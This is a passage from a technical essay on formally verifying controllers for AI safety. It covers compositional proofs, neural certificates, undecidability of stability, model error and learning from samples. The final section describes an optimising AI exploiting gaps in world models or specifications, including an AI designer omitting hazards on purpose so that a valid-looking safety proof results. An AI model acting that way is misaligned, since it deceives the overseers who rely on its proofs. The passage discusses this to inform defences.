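- From a safe state, every input that satisfies the assumption leads to another safe state.
- In every safe state, the output satisfies the guarantee.

A third check covers the connections between the parts. The guarantees of all the parts, together with any assumption about the outside world, must imply each part's assumption. This check involves only the parts' inputs and outputs, so it can ignore their internal states.

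Two parts can rely on each other without making the argument circular, because the argument uses induction over time. If both parts are in safe states now, both send acceptable outputs now, so both will be in safe states one step later. Once both are in safe states, they therefore stay safe forever.

This doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose two machines each guarantee to send a message some time after receiving one. Both guarantees hold even if neither machine ever sends anything. Proving that a system of connected parts settles down therefore requires a further condition on how strongly the parts affect each other.

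### Two stable parts

Take two parts with one variable each:

x⁺ = 0.5x + ay
y⁺ = 0.5y + bx

where a and b are not negative. Without the coupling terms, each variable halves at every step. Now start both at 1. With a = b = 0.4, both fall to 0.9, then 0.81, and eventually approach zero. With a = b = 0.6, both rise to 1.1, then 1.21, and grow without limit. The separate parts are the same in both cases, so a proof that ignores the coupling cannot distinguish them.

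For an assume-guarantee proof, let the first part guarantee |x| ≤ X and the second |y| ≤ Y. After one step, |x| is at most 0.5X + aY and |y| is at most 0.5Y + bX. If a and b are positive, both new limits are smaller than the old ones when

2a < X/Y < 1/(2b)

A suitable ratio exists exactly when ab is below 0.25. Both limits then shrink by at least a fixed percentage at every step, so x and y approach zero. If ab is 0.25 or more, the system is unstable or fails to settle, so the method gives the exact answer for this system. Control engineers call this requirement a *small-gain condition*, which ensures that a disturbance shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

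Even in this example, the proof depends on the choice of limits. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, ab is 0.18 and the system is stable. But with the limits |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, the proof fails because |x| could reach 1.4. The limits |x| ≤ 2 and |y| ≤ 1 work, since one step reduces them to 1.9 and 0.9.

Limits on size can also leave out important information, such as the direction in which each part pushes the other. Suppose a = 0.6 and b = −0.6, so the two parts push in opposite directions. This system is stable because x² + y² falls to 61% of its previous value at every step. The part-by-part proof still fails because it uses only the sizes of the two couplings, whose product, 0.36, is too large. A more detailed interface could fix this, but it would save less work as it recorded more about a neighbour.

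### Splitting a task into stages

A long task can also be divided in time. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presents CLAPS, a method that turns a specification into a graph. Each node is a region of the state space, and each edge is the task of getting from one region to another without entering an unsafe state. For each edge, CLAPS trains a separate neural controller and a reach-avoid supermartingale, the certificate for such tasks. It then searches for the highest probability of success it can prove.

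If two consecutive stages each succeed with probability at least 90%, both succeed with probability at least 81%. The probabilities can be multiplied because the second guarantee holds from every state in the region where the first stage ends, regardless of how the system got there.

The program works through the graph from the start and keeps the highest product for each region. If this product is already below the probability required for the whole task, the program doesn't train controllers for the edges leading out of that region.

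Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS on a square of nine rooms. An agent had to travel from the bottom left room to the top right one without hitting a wall, while random noise disturbed every step. They first used their earlier method to train and verify one controller for the whole journey. The controller they had trained as a starting point sometimes hit a wall, and the program ran out of time without proving any guarantee. CLAPS then found a route in three stages:

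| Stage | Proven probability of success |
|---|---|
| Bottom left to middle left | 72.3% |
| Middle left to middle right | 61.5% |
| Middle right to top right | 74.5% |
| Whole journey | 33.0% |

Dividing the task made a proof possible, but a 33% guarantee is far too weak for a real vehicle. The true probability of success may be much higher, since none of the simulated journeys in the paper's plots hit a wall.

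Because the guarantees for each stage are multiplied, the overall guarantee weakens quickly as the number of stages grows. Ten stages guaranteed at 75% each give an overall guarantee of less than 6%, and a 99% guarantee over ten stages requires about 99.9% for each. Shorter stages are easier to verify, but a task needs more of them. For example, CLAPS proved a guarantee of 57.7% for going from the bottom left room to the bottom right one in a single stage. For the same trip in two stages through the middle room, it proved 75.1% and 71.4%, which multiply to only 53.6%.

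To reduce this loss, Žikelić and colleagues proved a tighter bound for each stage. In the original theorem, the probability of failure is at most 1/λ, where λ is the certificate's required minimum at unsafe states. They use two further facts. The certificate's expected value shrinks by a factor γ at every step, and its actual value can rise only by a limited amount per step, so the system needs at least some number N of steps to become unsafe. The probability of failure is then at most

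γᴺ/λ

In the paper's example, γ is 0.99 and N is 2λ. With λ = 100, the proven probability of success rises from 99% to about 99.87%. The old theorem would need a λ of about 750, and so a much steeper certificate, to reach the same result.

CLAPS divides the journey into stages, but the certificate for each stage still covers every state variable. The nine-room system has only two variables. A robot with twenty would need a certificate in all twenty for each stage, so the computation needed to check the certificates would still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

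### One check for fifty vehicles

A line of vehicles can be divided into parts that each have only a few variables. If every vehicle passes on a change of speed 10% larger than the one it receives, a change of 1 metre per second grows to nearly 7 after twenty vehicles. *String stability* means that disturbances do not grow in this way. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train a neural network Vᵢ for each vehicle i, which measures how far the vehicle is from its normal state. At every step, it must satisfy

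Vᵢ(xᵢ⁺) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ|

The sum runs over the vehicle itself and its neighbours. The γᵢⱼ measure their influence, dᵢ is an outside disturbance, and ψ limits its effect. The small-gain condition requires the γᵢⱼ for each vehicle to add up to at most 1 − ε, for some fixed ε above zero. Without disturbances, the largest V in the line then falls by at least a fraction ε at every step, however many vehicles there are.

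The program learns these numbers along with the certificates and rescales them so that the sums always meet the small-gain condition. A neural network verifier then looks for counterexamples to the inequality. Each check covers only one vehicle and its neighbours.

If two vehicles have the same equations, the same controller and the same kinds of neighbours, they lead to the same check, so the verifier can do it once for both. Zhou and colleagues compared this with training and checking everything, with a limit of four hours. They used a line of automated and human-driven vehicles, a formation of drones, and a microgrid with many inverters, which are devices that feed power into it:

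| System | Number of parts | Everything | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,108 s |
| Vehicles | 50 | timed out | 1,108 s |
| Drones | 6 | timed out | 1,200 s |
| Drones | 20 | timed out | 1,210 s |
| Inverters | 10 | timed out | 920 s |
| Inverters | 50 | timed out | 1,051 s |

When similar parts can share a certificate, verifying fifty parts takes hardly longer than verifying ten, because the work depends on the number of different kinds of part. But a grid with fifty different generators could need fifty certificates, and the program ran out of time on only six drones when it treated each one separately.

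Parts that differ slightly can sometimes share a certificate V. If the equations depend linearly on some parameters and V is convex (its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points), checking the extreme combinations of the parameters covers all the combinations in between.

Old proofs can also remain valid when the system grows. If each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, adding more at the back doesn't affect the proofs for those in front. When Zhou and colleagues added five vehicles to a verified line of five, checking only the new ones reduced verification time from 236 to 61 seconds. Total time, including training, fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds because training took most of it.

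In simulations with a strong disturbance, the original controller let speed errors grow by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. An earlier compositional method, which guarantees stability but not string stability, reduced the maximum factor to 1.12. The new controller reduced it to 0.99, so the errors did not grow.

Applying the proof to real vehicles depends on strong assumptions. Instead of requiring the exact equations of motion, Zhou and colleagues train another neural network to imitate the system and run the verifier on that network. To cover the network's errors, they add a safety margin based on the largest error they measured at a grid of points and a limit on how quickly the true system's behaviour can change between those points. They assume engineers know this limit from physics. If the assumed limit is too low, the proof may not apply to the real system. The guarantee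 also contains no probabilities, so it cannot bound the chance of a collision.

### Combining Lyapunov functions

Capucci and Myers use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, to look for rules that apply to many kinds of system. In their framework, a wiring diagram and the parts it connects are mathematical objects of the same general type, and each can have a certificate. Combining these certificates gives one for the whole system. This certificate again has an assumption and a guarantee, so the whole system can serve as a part of a larger one.

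Another of their rules covers coarse-graining. If a simplified model has a certificate and the simplification preserves how the system moves, the original model has one too.

Their most detailed application is to Lyapunov functions for systems with inputs. A small example shows the idea. Suppose one part acts on another:

ẋ = −x
ẏ = −y + 0.5x

The Lyapunov function is x² for the first part and y² for the second. x² falls at rate 2x². The rate of change of y² is −2y² + xy, which is at most −1.5y² + 0.5x². The first part can therefore push y² up at a rate of at most 0.5x². x² falls four times as fast as that, so the sum x² + y² still falls.

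Capucci and Myers track how much of this decay each connection uses up, a quantity they call *slack*. The slacks add up as more parts are connected, and the proof works only if some decay is left at the end.

If the coupling is 3x instead of 0.5x, the first part can push y² up at a rate of 9x² by a similar estimate, so the decay of x² no longer offsets it. The system is still stable, and 10x² + y² works as a Lyapunov function. As with the bands for x and y, the proof needs the right weights on the parts.

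Capucci and Myers provide the theory but no software or experiments. Their framework includes partially observable Markov decision processes, in which chance affects the state and the controller sees only part of it, but they leave developing this case to future work. They also hope to extend the method to supermartingale certificates for ω-regular properties. Verifying controllers for systems affected by chance will require these extensions.

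### Finding the right division

Someone still has to choose the parts and their interfaces. An assumption paired with a guarantee is often called a *contract*. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that designing contracts is much harder than using given ones, especially when parts depend on each other in a loop. Their method searches for contracts automatically, but only for linear systems whose parts affect each other weakly.

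*Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) likewise identifies finding a small enough assumption as the main challenge. A complete description of the neighbour always works as an assumption, but the verifier must then analyse the whole system again. A shorter assumption saves more work but may leave out something the proof needs.

The nine-room experiment shows how hard it can be to guess a good division. The simplest route goes through the bottom right room. CLAPS found controllers with proven guarantees for reaching that room, but could not verify the next stage. Its systematic search found a different route through rooms and regions that people had already chosen.

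An untrusted AI system could propose contracts, because a bad contract fails the check just as a bad certificate does. For example, a language model might suggest dividing a power grid where only a few lines join two regions. Dividing a system would not help if every part strongly affects every other, because an accurate interface could then be almost as complicated as the system itself.

### A common language for world models

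Contracts are useful only if they mean the same thing on both sides. Suppose a weather model guarantees that wind power stays above a certain level with probability 99%. If this applies to each second separately, a drop below that level at some point in an hour could still be very likely. If it applies to the whole hour, the chance of any drop is at most 1%. A contract with a grid model that calculates second by second needs to specify which is meant.

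Dalrymple had this kind of problem in mind in 2023 when he called a compositional way of building world models the hard part, or at least the part to work on first. He wanted a language that could express several scientific explanations of the same thing at different levels of detail, each with its own range of validity. The language would also allow time, space and state to each be discrete or continuous.

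The language also has to combine known probabilities with Knightian uncertainty. In the example of the drone in the wide corridor, the gusts have known probabilities. A side wind that shifts the drone by up to 0.1 metres in either direction at each step, with no known odds, would add Knightian uncertainty. The model would then contain a set of possible probability distributions, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. With x⁴ as the certificate, the bound on the probability of touching a wall rises from 0.225% to 1.7%. The higher bound holds even if the side wind always blows in the worst direction.

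Dalrymple's order of work makes sense, because nobody can prove a large system safe part by part without a precise way to connect the parts. But the language may not be the hardest problem. The nine-room world model was already complete and had only two variables, yet the best guarantee for the journey was 33%. A better language would not have made the certificates tighter or stopped the probabilities from shrinking when multiplied. Zhou and colleagues handled a system of fifty parts without a universal language, using a theorem suited to one type of network.

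Ammann sets out a similar goal for ARIA's programme. The programme plans to build a common foundation on which people can define and combine specialised modelling languages. This foundation should cover discrete, continuous and random systems, as well as both kinds of uncertainty. The state space need only be *σ-compact*, a technical condition that ordinary continuous spaces with any finite number of variables satisfy.

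Ammann is betting mainly that category theory can provide this foundation, because circuits, computer programs and many scientific models can be described as diagrams of connected parts. She compares the goal to the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which later became the basis for the database language SQL. The planned output includes precise definitions of the languages, operations for combining models, and a format that lets people and AI systems track changes.

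In May 2026, the tooling part of the programme was fully funded, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. The work it has funded includes the completeness theorem by Abate and Ichtchenko and the theory by Capucci and Myers. The common modelling language and the certificate language were still plans. Ammann lists energy grids, medical devices and epidemics among the systems the modelling language should eventually be able to model, but presents no completed model of any of them.

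## What do a failed search and a finished proof leave unknown?

Better languages and tools won't make every search succeed. When an AI system looks for a certificate and finds none, the controller may be unsafe, but the search can also fail when the controller is safe. Some of the reasons for such failures are mathematical and apply to any searcher, however capable.

### Safe systems without short proofs

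A problem belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square. A problem belongs to *PSPACE* if a computer can solve it with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP because a computer can try every possible certificate in turn and reuse the same memory.

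When a short list of rules describes a system with n yes/no variables, deciding whether the system can reach an unsafe state is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and a computer can quickly translate every other PSPACE problem into it. Deciding whether the system is safe is also PSPACE-complete. If every safe system had a short, quickly checkable certificate, every PSPACE problem would therefore be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Nobody has proved that they differ, but nearly all complexity theorists believe they do.

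For example, suppose a system searches every line of play in a board game of at most n moves and becomes unsafe only if it finds that White can force a win. A safety certificate for this system proves that White has no winning strategy. Some games may have a short proof of this, but in general nobody knows a proof much shorter than one that lists a reply to everything White could try.

If NP and PSPACE differ, some safe systems have no short certificate. A longer check may still be feasible, such as using bound propagation to examine three million regions, as was done for one neural barrier.

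### Questions that no algorithm can settle

*Hybrid systems* combine continuous motion with sudden switches, like a room with a thermostat. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it ever reaches an unsafe state, because hybrid systems can simulate computer programs. If the unsafe state is "the program has halted", an algorithm that decides safety would also decide whether the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

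Two numbers, x and y, are enough to store a computer's memory. The digits of x can hold everything to the left of the current position, and the digits of y everything to the right. For example, multiplying 0.4712 by 10 and removing the whole-number part gives 0.712, which moves the position past the digit 4. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work that imitates computers with piecewise-linear rules in two dimensions.

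The question stayed open much longer for smooth polynomial equations. In the 1970s Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm could decide if a resting point of a system of such equations is stable, meaning that trajectories starting close to it stay close. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved that no such algorithm exists. For a fixed program and any input, Korda constructs a polynomial system that is stable exactly when the program halts on that input.

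The main difficulty is that stability concerns every starting state, including those that don't match any sensible stage of a computation. The imitated computer therefore keeps restarting, running the program for one step, then two, then three, and each restart clears the memory and loads the correct input. If the program halts after T steps, the computer restarts at most about T times, whatever state it began in. Otherwise it restarts forever. Each restart pushes the system outwards, so the system is stable only if the number of restarts is limited.

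Korda verified the main theorem in Lean. He found a proof for as few as five variables, but the five-variable proof is not yet in Lean, and the cases of three and four variables remain open. Shevchenko and colleagues note that he obtained his result with AI systems.

Their own theorem concerns global asymptotic stability, which also requires every trajectory to approach the resting point. It covers homogeneous polynomial systems, in which all terms have the same degree. No algorithm can decide this kind of stability either, but Ahmadi and El Khadir had proved that every stable system of this type has a Lyapunov function that is a polynomial divided by a power of the distance from the resting point. For each degree, an algorithm by Alfred Tarski decides whether a suitable polynomial exists, so one can try degree 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. This search eventually finds a certificate if the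 system is stable, but runs forever if it is not.

Because stability is undecidable, no algorithm can calculate from the equations the degree at which to stop searching. If one could, finding nothing up to that degree would prove the system unstable, and stability would be decidable. A search that has failed for a year has ruled out some degrees, but the system may still be stable.

Other questions, such as controllability, don't allow this kind of search. A system is *controllable* if suitable inputs can steer it from any state to any other. Shevchenko and Jun Liu also proved that no program can list all the controllable polynomial systems. If each had a certificate that a computer could check, a program could list them by trying every possible certificate on every system. So for any kind of computer-checkable certificate, some controllable systems have no certificate of any length.

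### Looking in too small a class

A search can also fail because it considers only some kinds of function. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, give a strikingly small example:

ẋ = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³
ẏ = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³

In terms of the distance r from the resting point and the angle θ, this becomes

ṙ = r³(5 cos 2θ − 1)
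θ̇ = r²

The state circles the resting point, moving outwards in some directions and inwards in others. Over a full turn the cosine averages to zero, and the distance shrinks to about 0.2% of its starting value. The system is therefore stable, and r² · exp(−5 sin 2θ) is a Lyapunov function for it. The exponential corrects for the stretches where the state moves outwards.

No polynomial of any degree is a Lyapunov function for this system. The proof depends on how strongly a candidate's logarithm varies around the circle, relative to the candidate's degree. By the measure Liu and Fitzsimmons use, a Lyapunov function for this system needs a value of at least 1.5, but every suitable polynomial has a value below 1. A sum-of-squares program would therefore fail at every degree. Allowing division solves the problem, since r² times the fifth power of (x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²) is also a Lyapunov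 function.

The theorem excludes every function that equals a convergent power series near the resting point. Any neural network built from tanh neurons is such a function, so it cannot meet the exact conditions there, however long it is trained.

Earlier examples were less severe or less simple. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) describes a stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function, but the obstacle is that its trajectories grow quickly far from the resting point. Such a system can still have a polynomial Lyapunov function on a bounded region, which is usually all an engineer needs. In *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018), the obstacle is at the resting point itself, but the equations have degree seven.

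### Choosing a controller that can be proved safe

Supporters of formal verification reply that engineers needn't verify arbitrary systems. Despite the halting problem, programmers still write programs whose loops provably end. Similarly, a designer can reject a controller they can't verify and train another.

In Liu and Fitzsimmons's example, this may take only a small change. If the controller can add a weak pull towards the resting point (−x in the first equation and −y in the second), the ordinary function x² + y² falls everywhere within a distance of 0.5 from that point, because the pull is stronger there than the cubic terms.

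The undecidability proofs also require the system to have unlimited memory, stored in ever finer digits or ever larger numbers. A gust that shifts x by a millionth would destroy everything stored beyond the sixth digit. The PSPACE result doesn't depend on infinite precision, but it too concerns the worst case, such as a system whose changes in position encode the moves of a board game, which a drone has no need to do.

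This reply is convincing for the controller but less so for the world model, because designers can choose a simple control law but have no control over how complex the weather is. They can use a simpler model of the weather that allows for more kinds of wind, but this loosens the bound. Insisting on a provable controller may also mean giving up some performance.

Without a confirmed counterexample, a failed search is weak evidence against a controller. The search may simply have run out of time, as happened with most of the systems that LLM2Cert left unresolved.

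### When the model is wrong

A valid proof rules out failures only in the model. For the drone in the wide corridor, the best certificate showed that the probability of touching a wall within 100 steps was at most about 10⁻⁴². But the model doesn't include doors. If somebody opens a door about once in 10,000 steps and the draught pushes the drone 3 metres sideways, the proof is still correct, but the true probability of hitting a wall within 100 steps is about 1%.

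Critics of formal verification for AI safety accept that proofs work for computer programs and circuits, where the rules are fully known. But they think most of the serious dangers arise where the rules are not fully known. For example, a proof that a self-driving car will never crash would be worth a fortune, and no manufacturer has one.

Biology is harder still, because proving that a new virus is harmless would require a model of what it does in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, which researchers had chosen for being as simple as possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the body's present state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because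 toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer these facts from data and allow cautiously for the uncertainty.

For social harms, it may not even be clear what to model. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads anyone depends on who reads it and where they repeat it. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it with the wrong date.

The critics also doubt that a proof supplied with a product can be enough to assure the buyer. Anyone can check a proof about the design of a DNA synthesiser, but a buyer must also know that the actual machine matches the design, with no faulty parts or hidden changes. This takes inspections, and the buyer has to trust the inspectors. Someone who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect it at all.

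The critics also don't expect better AI to remove these obstacles soon. Korda's theorem suggests that AI can already help with difficult proofs, but a better prover doesn't supply missing measurements of human cells.

### Narrower claims and cautious models

Part of this criticism targets advocates who promised certainty, for example that an AI system could never invent a biological weapon. The Guaranteed Safe AI framework requires only a probability bound that accounts for doubts about the model. For the drone, a more cautious model might allow anything to happen with a probability of up to 1 in 10,000 at each step. The proven bound is then weaker, at about 1%, but it covers the door and every other surprise within that 1 in 10,000 limit.

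A narrower specification can also avoid the hardest modelling. The designers of a DNA synthesiser could try to prove that it makes only sequences with a valid digital signature from a regulator, rather than that it makes nothing harmful. This proof would cover software and electronics, with no need to model the human body. Experts would still have to use biological judgement to decide which sequences to sign, but the machine couldn't make unsigned sequences if the proof holds and nobody has tampered with the hardware.

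Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. A black-box simulator is near the bottom, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of physics is near the top. They expect real systems to mix levels, with rigorous models of the systems' own sensors and weaker ones of people. The overall guarantee can then be no better than the weakest model it depends on.

They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while later engineers, with a better theory, reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. None of these engineers had a complete model of a bridge. This is a fair answer to the claim that only a perfect model is useful. But bridge builders could learn from many collapses, and a society may not get that chance with a very powerful AI system.

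A model also only needs to be accurate where the system goes. Suppose the drone's model is accurate within 1 metre of the centre line, and a proof based on it shows that the drone almost never leaves that strip. The argument isn't circular, because the model correctly describes the next step whenever the drone is inside the strip, so the bound on the chance of leaving is also correct. The model's errors outside the strip affect only the rare flights that leave it.

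During operation, a monitor can test the model's assumptions. In the drone's model, a gust of more than 0.5 metres should occur about once in 1.7 million steps. If two occur in one afternoon, the model is almost certainly wrong, and a backup controller can land the drone. The backup needs its own proof, based on weaker assumptions, because it takes over when the main model has failed. A monitor can react to winds that gradually strengthen, but even with a backup it can't save the drone from a single gust that pushes it straight into the wall.

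With these changes, formal verification looks useful for drones, power grids and laboratory machines, whose designers already work with models. The critics' case remains strong where harm depends on how human bodies or societies react.

### What samples can certify

When nobody knows the true model, guarantees have to come from observation. The drone's cautious model, for example, needs evidence that surprises occur in at most 1 in 10,000 steps. If testers see no surprises in 30,000 independent steps, they can claim this limit with 95% confidence. But if all the doors were locked during the tests, the limit doesn't apply to a working day.

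Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is far from certain, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing its first million without one. Reaching 95% confidence takes three million miles without a failure. The result also stops applying if other drivers get used to autonomous vehicles and become more aggressive around them.

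Tests like these can bound the chance of a failure within a fixed time, but requirements with no time limit are harder to check. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether samples can show that a given controller eventually reaches its target with probability 1 in a system with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities.

Without further information, test runs cannot settle whether a controller reaches its target with probability 1. For example, a robot stuck in a corner might get free with some unknown probability ε at each step and then reach its target. It eventually succeeds with probability 1 if ε is above zero, and never succeeds if ε is zero. Until the robot gets free, the two cases look the same. A 95% chance of seeing it get free takes about 3,000 steps if ε is one in a thousand, and about three million if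 ε is one in a million. Because ε is unknown, no number of steps chosen in advance is enough. For the same reason, test runs alone cannot check a certificate that an AI system has proposed.

The problem becomes solvable if one knows a number p_min such that every transition that can happen at all has at least this probability. A learner then estimates the transition probabilities from samples and calculates V, the average number of steps to the target from each state. In the learned model, V falls by exactly 1 per step on average. If the errors in the learned probabilities add up to η, and the largest value of V is B, then V falls in the real system by at least

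1 − Bη

If this is positive, V is a valid certificate for the real system too.

In the worst case, if p_min is 0.1 and the shortest route to the target is at most five steps, the proof requires a total error of at most about one in 32 million. For ten steps, the limit is about one in 200 trillion. The number of samples grows as a power of the inverse of this error, so it is exponential in the distance. Akshay and colleagues don't know whether a better method could avoid this.

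They also calculated certificates for seven small models and tested each on a slightly altered version that played the part of the real system. These are five of the results:

| Model | Longest average time to target | Guaranteed fall in V | Actual smallest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Chain | 16 steps | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| Cycle, 10% chance of progress | 20 steps | 0.60 | 0.93 |
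| Cycle, 1% chance of progress | 200 steps | none | 0.50 |
| 100 states | 10,667 steps | none | 0.96 |

All seven certificates stayed valid, although the theory guaranteed only four of them. The formula is pessimistic because it applies the longest waiting time to every error, wherever it occurs. Still, users of an unknown system can't see the last column and have to rely on the guarantee. They also have to get p_min from another source, because samples can't rule out an even rarer transition.

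### Gaps that an optimiser can find

The calculation for a model that is wrong with probability ε at each step assumes that the errors occur at random. An optimising controller can run into them far more often. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 possible routes, and the world model wrongly classifies ten of them as safe because it doesn't know about the forklift trucks there. A robot that picks a certified route at random will rarely choose one of the ten. But if those ten are the fastest, a robot that looks for the fastest certified route will choose one of them every time.

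*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it, and to keep comparing the model with reality as conditions change. The paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments. Current estimates of a model's error, Delgrange notes, often assume that the data stay the same or that someone has already explored every state. These assumptions fail when a controller starts going to new places.

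Specifications have gaps of the same kind. A building code works partly because the engineers who follow it want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a weakness that no rule mentions, and a proof of compliance would not reveal it. An AI designer can introduce such a weakness without intending to, simply by minimising cost, if the weaker bridge is cheaper and still satisfies every rule.

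Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no reward for pushing further. They also suggest requiring a controller to satisfy several specifications at once, in the hope that the specifications don't all share the same gap. More detailed rules help where engineers know how things fail, but for open-ended tasks such as giving advice, nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers every case.

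The danger is greater if the AI system that designs the controller also writes the world model or the specification. It could leave the forklifts out of the model, by mistake or on purpose, and then produce a valid proof that the shortcut is safe. People or independent systems therefore have to check the model and the specification before the search begins.
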